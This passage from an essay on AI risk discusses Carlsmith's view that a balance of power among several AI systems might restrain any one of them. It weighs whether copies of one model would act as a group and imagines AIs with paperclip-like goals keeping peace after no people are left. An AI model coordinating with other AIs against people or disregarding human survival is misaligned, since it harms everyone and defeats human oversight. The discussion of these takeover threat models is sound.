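The remaining condition is that no single agent is in control. Carlsmith suggests that the fear of AI may be less about values than about the balance of power. Courts, elections and rival centres of power prevent anyone from becoming an all-powerful dictator, so people don't have to find out what their neighbours would do in that position. Several AI systems with different goals might restrain one another in the same way. A reader commenting on another of Carlsmith's essays compared such systems to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united but don't see themselves as a group.

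However, clever people share families, countries and political parties with everyone else, while copies of one AI model may have more in common with one another than with any person. Rivalry between AI systems protects people only if some of the systems care about people, or if people still have enough power to bargain. Carlsmith imagines a world divided between AI systems whose goals are to make paperclips, staples or thumbtacks. Those systems might keep a stable peace among themselves even if no people were left alive.
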